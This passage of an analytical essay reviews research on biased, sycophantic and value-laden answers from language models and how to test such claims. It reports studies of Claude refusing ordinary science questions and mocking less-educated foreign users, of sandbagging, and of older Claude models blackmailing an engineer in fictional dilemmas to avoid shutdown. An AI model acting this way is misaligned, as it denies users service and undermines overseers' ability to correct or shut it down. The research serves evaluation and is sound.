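A profile can also make an answer worse without making it more agreeable. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 1,700 questions, with and without a memory of the user. They checked whether the models brought in irrelevant personal details, repeated the same details across questions, or were sycophantic. Adding a memory lowered overall scores by 26.2 to 61.1 percent. On questions unrelated to the user's interests, GPT-4o mini scored 99.9 out of 100 for leaving out personal details when it had no memory, but between 38.0 and 77.6 when it had one, depending on the memory system. If a tester swapped an angler's profile for a violinist's, the answers might therefore differ only because one mentioned fishing and the other mentioned Bach.

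### Worse answers for some users

Models may also give some groups worse answers. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions preceded by short user biographies. Some questions covered school science, and others targeted common misconceptions.

The first biographies differed in many ways at once. One user was a Harvard-trained neuroscientist who played the violin, while another was a Texan called Jimmy who fished, repaired old cars and wrote in dialect. The researchers then made a better-controlled set with similar language and identical hobbies, varying only education and country. Claude answered 95.6 percent of the science questions correctly with no biography, 94.8 percent for a highly educated Iranian and 91.7 percent for a less educated American,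 but only 69.3 percent for a less educated Iranian.

The other models did not follow the same pattern. GPT-4 showed no significant differences on this set. Compared with no biography, Llama 3 did worse on science for all four users but better on the misconceptions for the less educated Iranian. All three models are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems.

Some of Claude's failures were refusals. It answered "nuclear" when a prompt with no biography asked which type of bomb releases much more of its energy as heat than conventional bombs do. But it told a less educated Russian user that it wasn't comfortable discussing explosives, and suggested talking about fishing or folk music instead. Across the experiments, it refused 10.9 percent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 percent without a biography. When Claude refused less educated users,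 Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged its language condescending or mocking about 44 percent of the time.

This is unequal service rather than agreement, though it is arguably a worse fault than flattery. The users had stated no answer for the model to agree with, and people who ask science questions don't want a refusal in mock dialect. The questions about misconceptions are harder to classify. Perez and colleagues had tested for what they called *sandbagging*, in which a model endorses misconceptions when the user appears less educated. If the model chooses a misconception because it expects the user to believe it, that could be a form of sycophancy. The drop in Claude's science scores suggests a more general failure, since few people are attached to a false belief about the answer to a school science question.

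### The minimum design for a claim about identity

To show that a model is more sycophantic toward Jamal than toward Greg, a tester has to separate agreement from ordinary mistakes. One way is to present every false claim in two forms. In one, the user asserts it: "I'm sure $200,000 is realistic for this job." In the other, the user just asks: "Is $200,000 realistic for this job?" Let *A* be the share of false claims the model endorses when the user asserts them, and *B* the share it endorses when the user asks. For a user from group *g*, the effect of asserting the claim is

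$$S_g = A_g - B_g$$

and the difference between the two users is

$$S_{\text{Jamal}} - S_{\text{Greg}}$$

Suppose, hypothetically, that a model endorses 40 percent of false claims when Jamal asserts them and 20 percent when Greg does. If it endorses 10 percent for each of them when they only ask whether the claims are true, then asserting a claim adds 30 percentage points for Jamal and 10 for Greg, so the model defers more to Jamal by 20 points. But if it endorses 30 percent when Jamal asks and 10 percent when Greg asks, asserting adds 10 points for both. The model is then less accurate for Jamal but no more sycophantic toward him. A test that recorded only the 40 and 20 percent would give the same result in both cases.

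The set also needs true claims, so that the tester can see whether the model disputes what Jamal gets right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a set with no claims labelled valid, so a model that objected to everything would have looked perfect. The tester should count refusals, condescension and irrelevant personal details separately, because a refusal would otherwise look like resistance to a false claim.

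Each claim must sound equally natural from either user, and the tester should write the claims before choosing the profiles. The two profiles should differ only in the cue for race, and any instruction about personalization should be the same for both. The tester also needs the usual checks, which are a profile without the cue, a condition with no profile, a harmless rewording of the profile, and confirmation that the model picks up the cue.

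This would support the claim that the model defers more to one group. To test whether it also tailors its answers to the views it associates with each group, the tester needs false statements that lean in opposite directions, such as some about tax policy that appeal to the left and others that appeal to the right. If the model accepts more of both kinds from Jamal, it is deferring to him in general. If it accepts more left-wing falsehoods from Jamal and more right-wing ones from Greg, it is probably inferring their politics from their race. The tester should write down the expected direction for each statement in advance, since it is easy to invent a motive for almost any difference afterward.

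Finally, the user's group must not be evidence for the claim. If Jamal says that his company makes lower offers to Black applicants, he may have seen something that Greg hasn't, so a model could reasonably give his word more weight. But his race is not evidence that a job that pays at most $130,000 will pay him $200,000.

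## Inferring values from the answers

A company's model suggests a salary of $120,000 for both Greg and Jamal, and the company announces that its model values racial equality. A competitor's model suggests $6,000 less for Jamal than for Greg, and a newspaper reports that the model values Black workers less. The company and the newspaper both infer a model's values from its salary suggestions, but a claim about values would also predict the model's behavior in situations nobody has tested.

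### What it would mean for a model to hold a value

If a manager values fair pay, we expect her to give equal raises for equal work and to object if a colleague proposes unequal ones. We also expect her to change her mind about a particular raise if she learns that one employee did twice as much work. A value in this sense is a stable disposition that shows across formats and situations and responds to reasons. This definition doesn't require consciousness, so we can ask whether a model has values without settling whether it has experiences.

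A model that valued equal pay would give Greg and Jamal the same figure whether the prompt indicated race with a name or a label, and whether the user asked for a number or a draft email to the employer. It would raise Jamal's figure if he mentioned a competing offer, but would not lower the figure because someone remarked that people from his neighborhood usually accept less.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, use a less demanding definition from decision theory. They call preferences coherent if they are complete (for any two outcomes, the model prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (if it prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, it also prefers *x* to *z*). A *utility function* can represent coherent preferences by giving preferred outcomes higher numbers. They argue that models whose choices fit such a function have values in a meaningful sense.

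Coherence alone seems too weak to show what a model values. A model that always picked the country whose name came first in the alphabet would have perfectly coherent preferences, but nobody would conclude that it valued Albanians above Zambians. Consistency also doesn't reveal which principle a model follows, since a racist principle applied consistently would still satisfy universalizability.

### Why equal answers may not show impartiality

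A model can give Greg and Jamal the same figure for reasons unrelated to fairness. It may not have inferred that Jamal is Black, since models often don't when a name is the only cue. Or it may suggest $120,000 to every marketing manager. A model that flatters everyone passes a swap test for sycophancy in the same way.

The model may also recognize the test. Correspondence audits are famous, and a short prompt containing a résumé with a distinctively Black name looks much like one, so a model could have learned to be careful in this setting. Karvonen and Marks found almost no bias with short prompts, but bias appeared when they added ordinary details about the company. That would fit this explanation, though the details could have had their effect in some other way.

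Or the developer may have trained the model on pairs of this kind. Demir and colleagues show what such training can achieve. They built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender and gave each pair one of three labels:

- *Invariant* (1,737 pairs): both versions should get the same answer. An example is a request for cooking instructions from a Black or a White user.
- *Dependent* (379 pairs): a correct answer needs the attribute, as when someone asks for notable female or male filmmakers.
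- *Agnostic* (466 pairs): a tailored answer and an untailored one are both acceptable, as with advice before a blind date.

Language models wrote and labeled the pairs, following a policy that the researchers developed with experts. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that the labels depend on moral judgments that people could dispute.

The researchers first trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 10,000 conversations that mentioned no people. The resulting model treated the groups almost alike but was unhelpful. They then trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, a separate *reward model* trained on human preferences scored them, and the training made the better-scoring answers more likely.

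Ordinary training made the answers more helpful but widened the differences between groups. On the yes-or-no decisions in DiscrimEval, it produced a larger gap than any of the four alternatives the researchers tried. It also did worst on all four measures of open-ended answers: whether the substance stayed the same, whether the answer assumed equal ability, whether the tone was even, and whether the model avoided unrequested comments about the person's group.

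The reward model partly caused this. It scored an identical answer about 0.24 points higher when the prompt described a White person instead of a Black one, and there was a similar gap between men and women. This constant gap can't affect training, which only compares answers to the same prompt. But the reward model also scored answers higher under the prompt they were written for, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender, so training rewarded the language model for tailoring its answers to the group.

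The four alternatives all use the two versions of a prompt together.

| Method | What the training uses | Typical fault in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Response Matching | The probabilities of each next token under the two prompts, which it pushes together | Short phrases about the person's group |
| Reward Symmetrization | The average of an answer's scores under the two prompts | Whole paragraphs about the person's group |
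| Reward Expectation Matching | The average score of the answers to each prompt, which it pushes together | Talk of identity or diversity, and changes in substance |
| Transformed Reward Expectation Matching | The same averages, after rewriting one set of answers for the other person | Some unrequested comments and disclaimers |

Reward Symmetrization has an obvious weakness. An answer that scores 10 under one prompt and 2 under the other averages 6, so it beats an answer that scores 5 under both. Reward Expectation Matching compares scores across prompts, but a reward model's scores for different prompts have no common scale. The last method avoids both problems by trying to minimize

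$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(E[r(x,y)] - E[r(x,\tau(y'))]\Big)^2 + \frac{1}{2}\Big(E[r(x',y')] - E[r(x',\tau(y))]\Big)^2$$

Here *x* and *x′* are the two prompts, *y* and *y′* are the model's answers to them, *r* is the reward model's score, and *E* is an average over many answers. The function *τ* rewrites an answer for the other person by swapping words such as "she" and "he". If *x* comes from a woman and *x′* from a man, the first term compares the answers written for her with those written for him, as if she had received both. The second term makes the same comparison as if he had received both.

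Response Matching did well on forced-choice questions but much worse on open-ended ones. Making each next word about as likely under both prompts can keep a one-letter answer the same. In a long answer, a small remaining difference in likelihood can lead the model to add a phrase under only one prompt, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

One model trained this way told a White user that race had no bearing on saving money, then gave general advice. It told a Black user to try Black-led financial institutions and churches, and cited supposed research that Black people who save regularly reach their goals 70 percent faster than those who don't. When asked what a female change management executive does, it worked gender inclusion into most of her duties, but it gave an ordinary job description for a male executive. Multiple-choice questions alone would not have revealed these differences.

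Transformed Reward Expectation Matching produced the best open-ended answers, but none of the methods kept the model as even-handed as it had been before reinforcement learning. When the training also included dependent pairs, this method preserved the quality of answers that ought to differ. But the DiscrimEval gap was as large as it was under ordinary training, and the model did worse than the ordinarily trained one on Wang and colleagues' questions that require distinguishing between groups. The experiments used one small model and three AI judges. The judges' agreement, corrected for chance, was only fair, so small differences between the methods may not mean much.

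Irpan and colleagues (2025) take another approach in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. They record the model's answer to a prompt without the part that might mislead it, then train the model to give the same answer, or produce the same internal activations, when that part is included. This suits sycophancy because a user's mistaken opinion shouldn't affect the answer to a factual question.

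Consistency training suits race less well. As Demir and colleagues point out, the method assumes that a clean prompt exists and that the model behaves well on it. Deleting Jamal's name leaves a question from an unidentified user, whom some models treat as White. Consistency training would then teach the model to give Jamal whatever it gives its default user. That may be fine for a salary, but it doesn't show that the default advice was good.

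Neither approach instills a value unless its effects spread beyond the training cases. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Teaching Claude Why*, using older Claude models. These models had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas worked much better, cutting its misbehavior on the test to about zero. Training on documents about how Claude should act and why also helped. The test dilemmas were not about discrimination, but a developer who trains a model on hundreds of cases that swap names like Greg and Jamal runs a similar risk of improving little except the test score.

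Two models can learn different values from the same fine-tuning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on synthetic documents about a *model spec*, which sets out how a model should behave. The values that models then adopted from the same fine-tuning could depend on which spec the documents described. Similarly, one model might learn from name pairs that race is irrelevant to what a job should pay, while another might learn to ignore race altogether. Both would give Greg and Jamal the same figure, but if Jamal asked whether his employer was underpaying its Black staff, only the first model would be likely to help him.

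### Whether models value some lives more than others

Unequal answers need the same careful interpretation. Jamal's lower figure might come from what his name suggests about class, or from pay patterns in the training text, even if the model has no preference for White users. Mazeika and colleagues make the much bolder claim that models value human lives differently depending on nationality.

Their prompt describes two outcomes, asks which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer, and allows only "A" or "B" as a reply. They ask about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, and treat the utility of an outcome as varying randomly around a mean *μ* with variance *σ*². The probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is then

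$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the means into a probability. For each country, they then fit a curve to the utility of saving *N* lives:

$$U(N) = a \ln N + b$$

The slope *a* measures how much the number of lives matters, and *b* is the utility of saving one life. The exchange rate between two countries is the number of lives in one that has the same utility as one life in the other. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives equaled one Japanese life. The model also ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and both above lives in the United States.

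A figure of ten to one sounds like contempt for Americans, but it depends heavily on the slope. Setting the utility of *N* American lives equal to that of one Japanese life gives

$$N = e^{(b_{\text{Japan}} - b_{\text{US}})/a_{\text{US}}}$$

Suppose the difference between the two *b* values is 1. One Japanese life is then worth about 2.7 American lives if the slope is 1, and about ten if the slope is 0.43. A model whose answers depend only weakly on how many people survive will therefore show a large exchange rate even if it favors one country only modestly.

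The prompt may also measure something other than how a model values lives. It presents the outcomes as "observations about the state of the world" and doesn't state that choosing one group means death for the other. News that a Nigerian patient has recovered might be especially welcome because it suggests that Nigerian hospitals are improving. A fairer test would state what happens to the people in the rejected option.

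The format also leaves out an obvious answer, that the lives count equally. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compares two rating scales for the same 11 countries. GPT-4o again favored some countries over others on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 24 models. When asked to state their preferences with "equal preference" and "depends" as options, the models chose one of these between 48.2 and 100 percent of the time.

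This weakens the claim about GPT-4o but doesn't refute it. Developers may have trained the model to call all lives equal, and Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that it might deny any preference if asked directly. A model can also show indifference in a forced choice. When offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o always answered "A", whichever option came first, but when the sum was $1,000 or $10,000, its choice didn't depend on the order. Mazeika and colleagues average over the two orders, so always answering "A" counts as an even split. If GPT-4o had been similarly indifferent between nationalities, its exchange rates should have been close to one.

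A forced choice might still bring out a habit that means little. A teacher with no favorites may always call on someone in the front row when nobody volunteers. That pattern would be real and slightly unfair to the students in the back, but it wouldn't show that she thinks less of them. Similarly, if GPT-4o ranks lives only when it has no other option, its ranking could have little influence on ordinary conversations, where it can decline to rank anyone.

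Mazeika and colleagues checked whether their rankings were stable. The utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version barely changed when the researchers asked the question in seven languages, varied its wording and option labels, or put it after a long piece of unrelated software work. These checks changed the prompt's form but not the purpose of the choice.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether models choose differently when their task changes. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, made the choices while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. On questions about countries, such as which has "better vibes", switching tasks significantly changed Llama 3.3 70B's choices in 37 percent of comparisons, while paraphrasing did so in only 10 percent.

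The order of 50 outcomes, which included deaths, money and nuclear war, hardly changed between tasks (the average rank correlation was 0.96), but the relative sizes of their utilities were much less stable. For a typical pair of outcomes, the ratio of the two utilities was 2.47 times as large in one task as in another. In school essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing "AI self-modification" above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in video scripts and for none in the other three conditions.

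There is decent evidence that models have a broad and stable order of priorities, with lives above money and nuclear war near the bottom. The evidence for a precise rate at which a model would trade one group's lives for another's is much weaker. Trhlik and colleagues also can't tell whether the task changed the model's preferences or only its guess about what the user wanted written. A speechwriter may likewise tailor drafts to an audience without changing her own views.

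### Whether stated preferences guide behavior

If a model really valued Japanese lives above American ones, the preference should affect more than its answers to questions about preferences. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for such an effect in seven models. They first had each model choose between outcomes that included saving people of different nationalities and religions. Rankings fitted to these choices predicted 94 percent of held-out choices, so the preferences were coherent.

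The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese texts. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked that outcome either high or low. Other models judged pairs of entries without seeing what the sponsor had promised.

Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The judges could detect better work, because entries written after an explicit appeal for effort won 76.8 percent of the time. The models also didn't ignore the promised outcomes, because when winning would fund something harmful, their entries won only 40.5 percent of the time against entries with no sponsor.

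Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate a model. Their experiment rules out only one way a ranking of lives could matter. A conscientious translator might care more about one charity than another and still translate equally well for both. A preference could also show in what a model recommends instead of how hard it works, and advice is the more relevant behavior for Jamal. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' refusals and their advice about donations followed their preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

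### Answers under an assigned persona

If a model gives more timid advice when told to play a Black career coach than when told to play a White one, the difference shows how it portrays Black coaches but doesn't establish that it would give Black users worse advice.

Mazeika and colleagues told a model "You are Joe Biden", or named another politician, and then asked their usual questions. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those of the simulated Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with those of the simulated Donald Trump. The model was predicting what each politician would choose, since it could hardly have held all their values at once.

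*Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta et al., 2024), the best-known early study of social personas, gave language models 19 personas and tested them on 24 sets of reasoning questions. When asked directly, ChatGPT rejected the idea that Black people are worse at mathematics. But when playing a Black person, it sometimes declined a question, saying that it required mathematical knowledge. This stereotyping is a serious fault in a product that plays characters, but the study doesn't show whether it also affected Black users. Testing that would have required changing the user's race instead of the model's persona.

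The models are old, but later work gives more reasons for caution. *Randomness, Not Representation* describes an attempt to make models answer survey questions as people from 15 countries would. With a simple instruction, the gap between the models' answers and human answers was on average about six times the gap between the answers of people in different countries. An optimized prompt reduced this to about twice. So a persona's answers may be a poor guide to the group's views as well as to the model's own values.

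Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, tested whether playing agreeable characters makes models more sycophantic. They had 13 small models rate the agreeableness of 275 characters, from harsh critics to gentle mediators. Each model then played the characters and responded to users who stated an opinion and asked for agreement. In nine of the models, more agreeable characters agreed with users more often. The correlation reached 0.87 for Llama 3.1 8B.

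Because each model both rated the characters and played them, a high correlation mainly shows that its performance matched its own idea of the character. The level of agreement tells a different story from the correlation. Llama endorsed 36 percent of the opinions as an ordinary assistant but only 5 percent, on average, when it played a character. A tester who used the personas to estimate how sycophantic Llama is would have come away with far too favorable a picture. (Many of the opinions had no right answer, so agreement with them wasn't always sycophantic anyway.)

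Mistaking a portrayal for the real thing can also affect training. Mazeika and colleagues tried to correct the values they had found by training a small Llama model to match the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. The citizens' profiles were based on US census data, but a larger Llama model cast their votes, so the small model may have learned how the larger model portrays Americans, including any stereotypes.

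### When stable patterns are good evidence

A defender of value attribution could reply that these doubts apply to people too. We can't inspect anyone's values directly. People behave differently in different settings, give different answers when a question is reworded, and often fail to act on preferences they sincerely report. We attribute values to them anyway because doing so helps us predict what they will do.

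Models pass part of that test. The utilities fitted to GPT-4o's choices predicted 92 percent of the choices held back from the fit, compared with 50.3 percent for a model that answered at random. When the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested answered open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they chose the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time. Accidents of wording are unlikely to have produced all of these results.

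The reply is right about dispositions. If a model suggests lower salaries to men called Jamal across thousands of varied prompts, it has a disposition to disadvantage them, and its developer should fix that disposition whether or not anyone calls it a value. But while a pattern in salary advice is good evidence about other salary advice, it is weaker evidence about reference letters and very weak evidence about whose life a model would save.

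A tester can support a broader claim by using the supposed value to predict the results of other tests. If the model gives Jamal a lower salary because it rates his work lower, it should also write him a weaker reference and predict a longer wait for his promotion. If only his salary figure is lower, pay patterns in the training text are a more likely explanation. Adding "The last two people in this job earned $120,000" to the prompt would help separate these explanations. If the gap disappeared, as it did when researchers gave models a car's book value, the model was probably using the name to fill in missing information.

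A tester who gets equal answers needs to run harder tests. The tester can place the two names among 50 rows of a budget spreadsheet, so that the task doesn't look like an audit. The tester can also use groups that are unlikely to have appeared in fairness training, including invented ones such as Kohler-Hausmann's Royals and non-Royals. If the model treats unfamiliar groups as evenly as Black and White users, it has probably learned more than a rule about particular names.

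Finally, the tester can give the model a bad reason to treat people differently. Suppose a manager writes, "Jamal's neighbors usually accept less, so let's offer him $114,000 and Greg $120,000. Draft both letters." A model that had only learned to ignore names might draft them without comment, while one that valued equal pay would at least point out that what Jamal's neighbors accept is no reason to pay him less for the same job.
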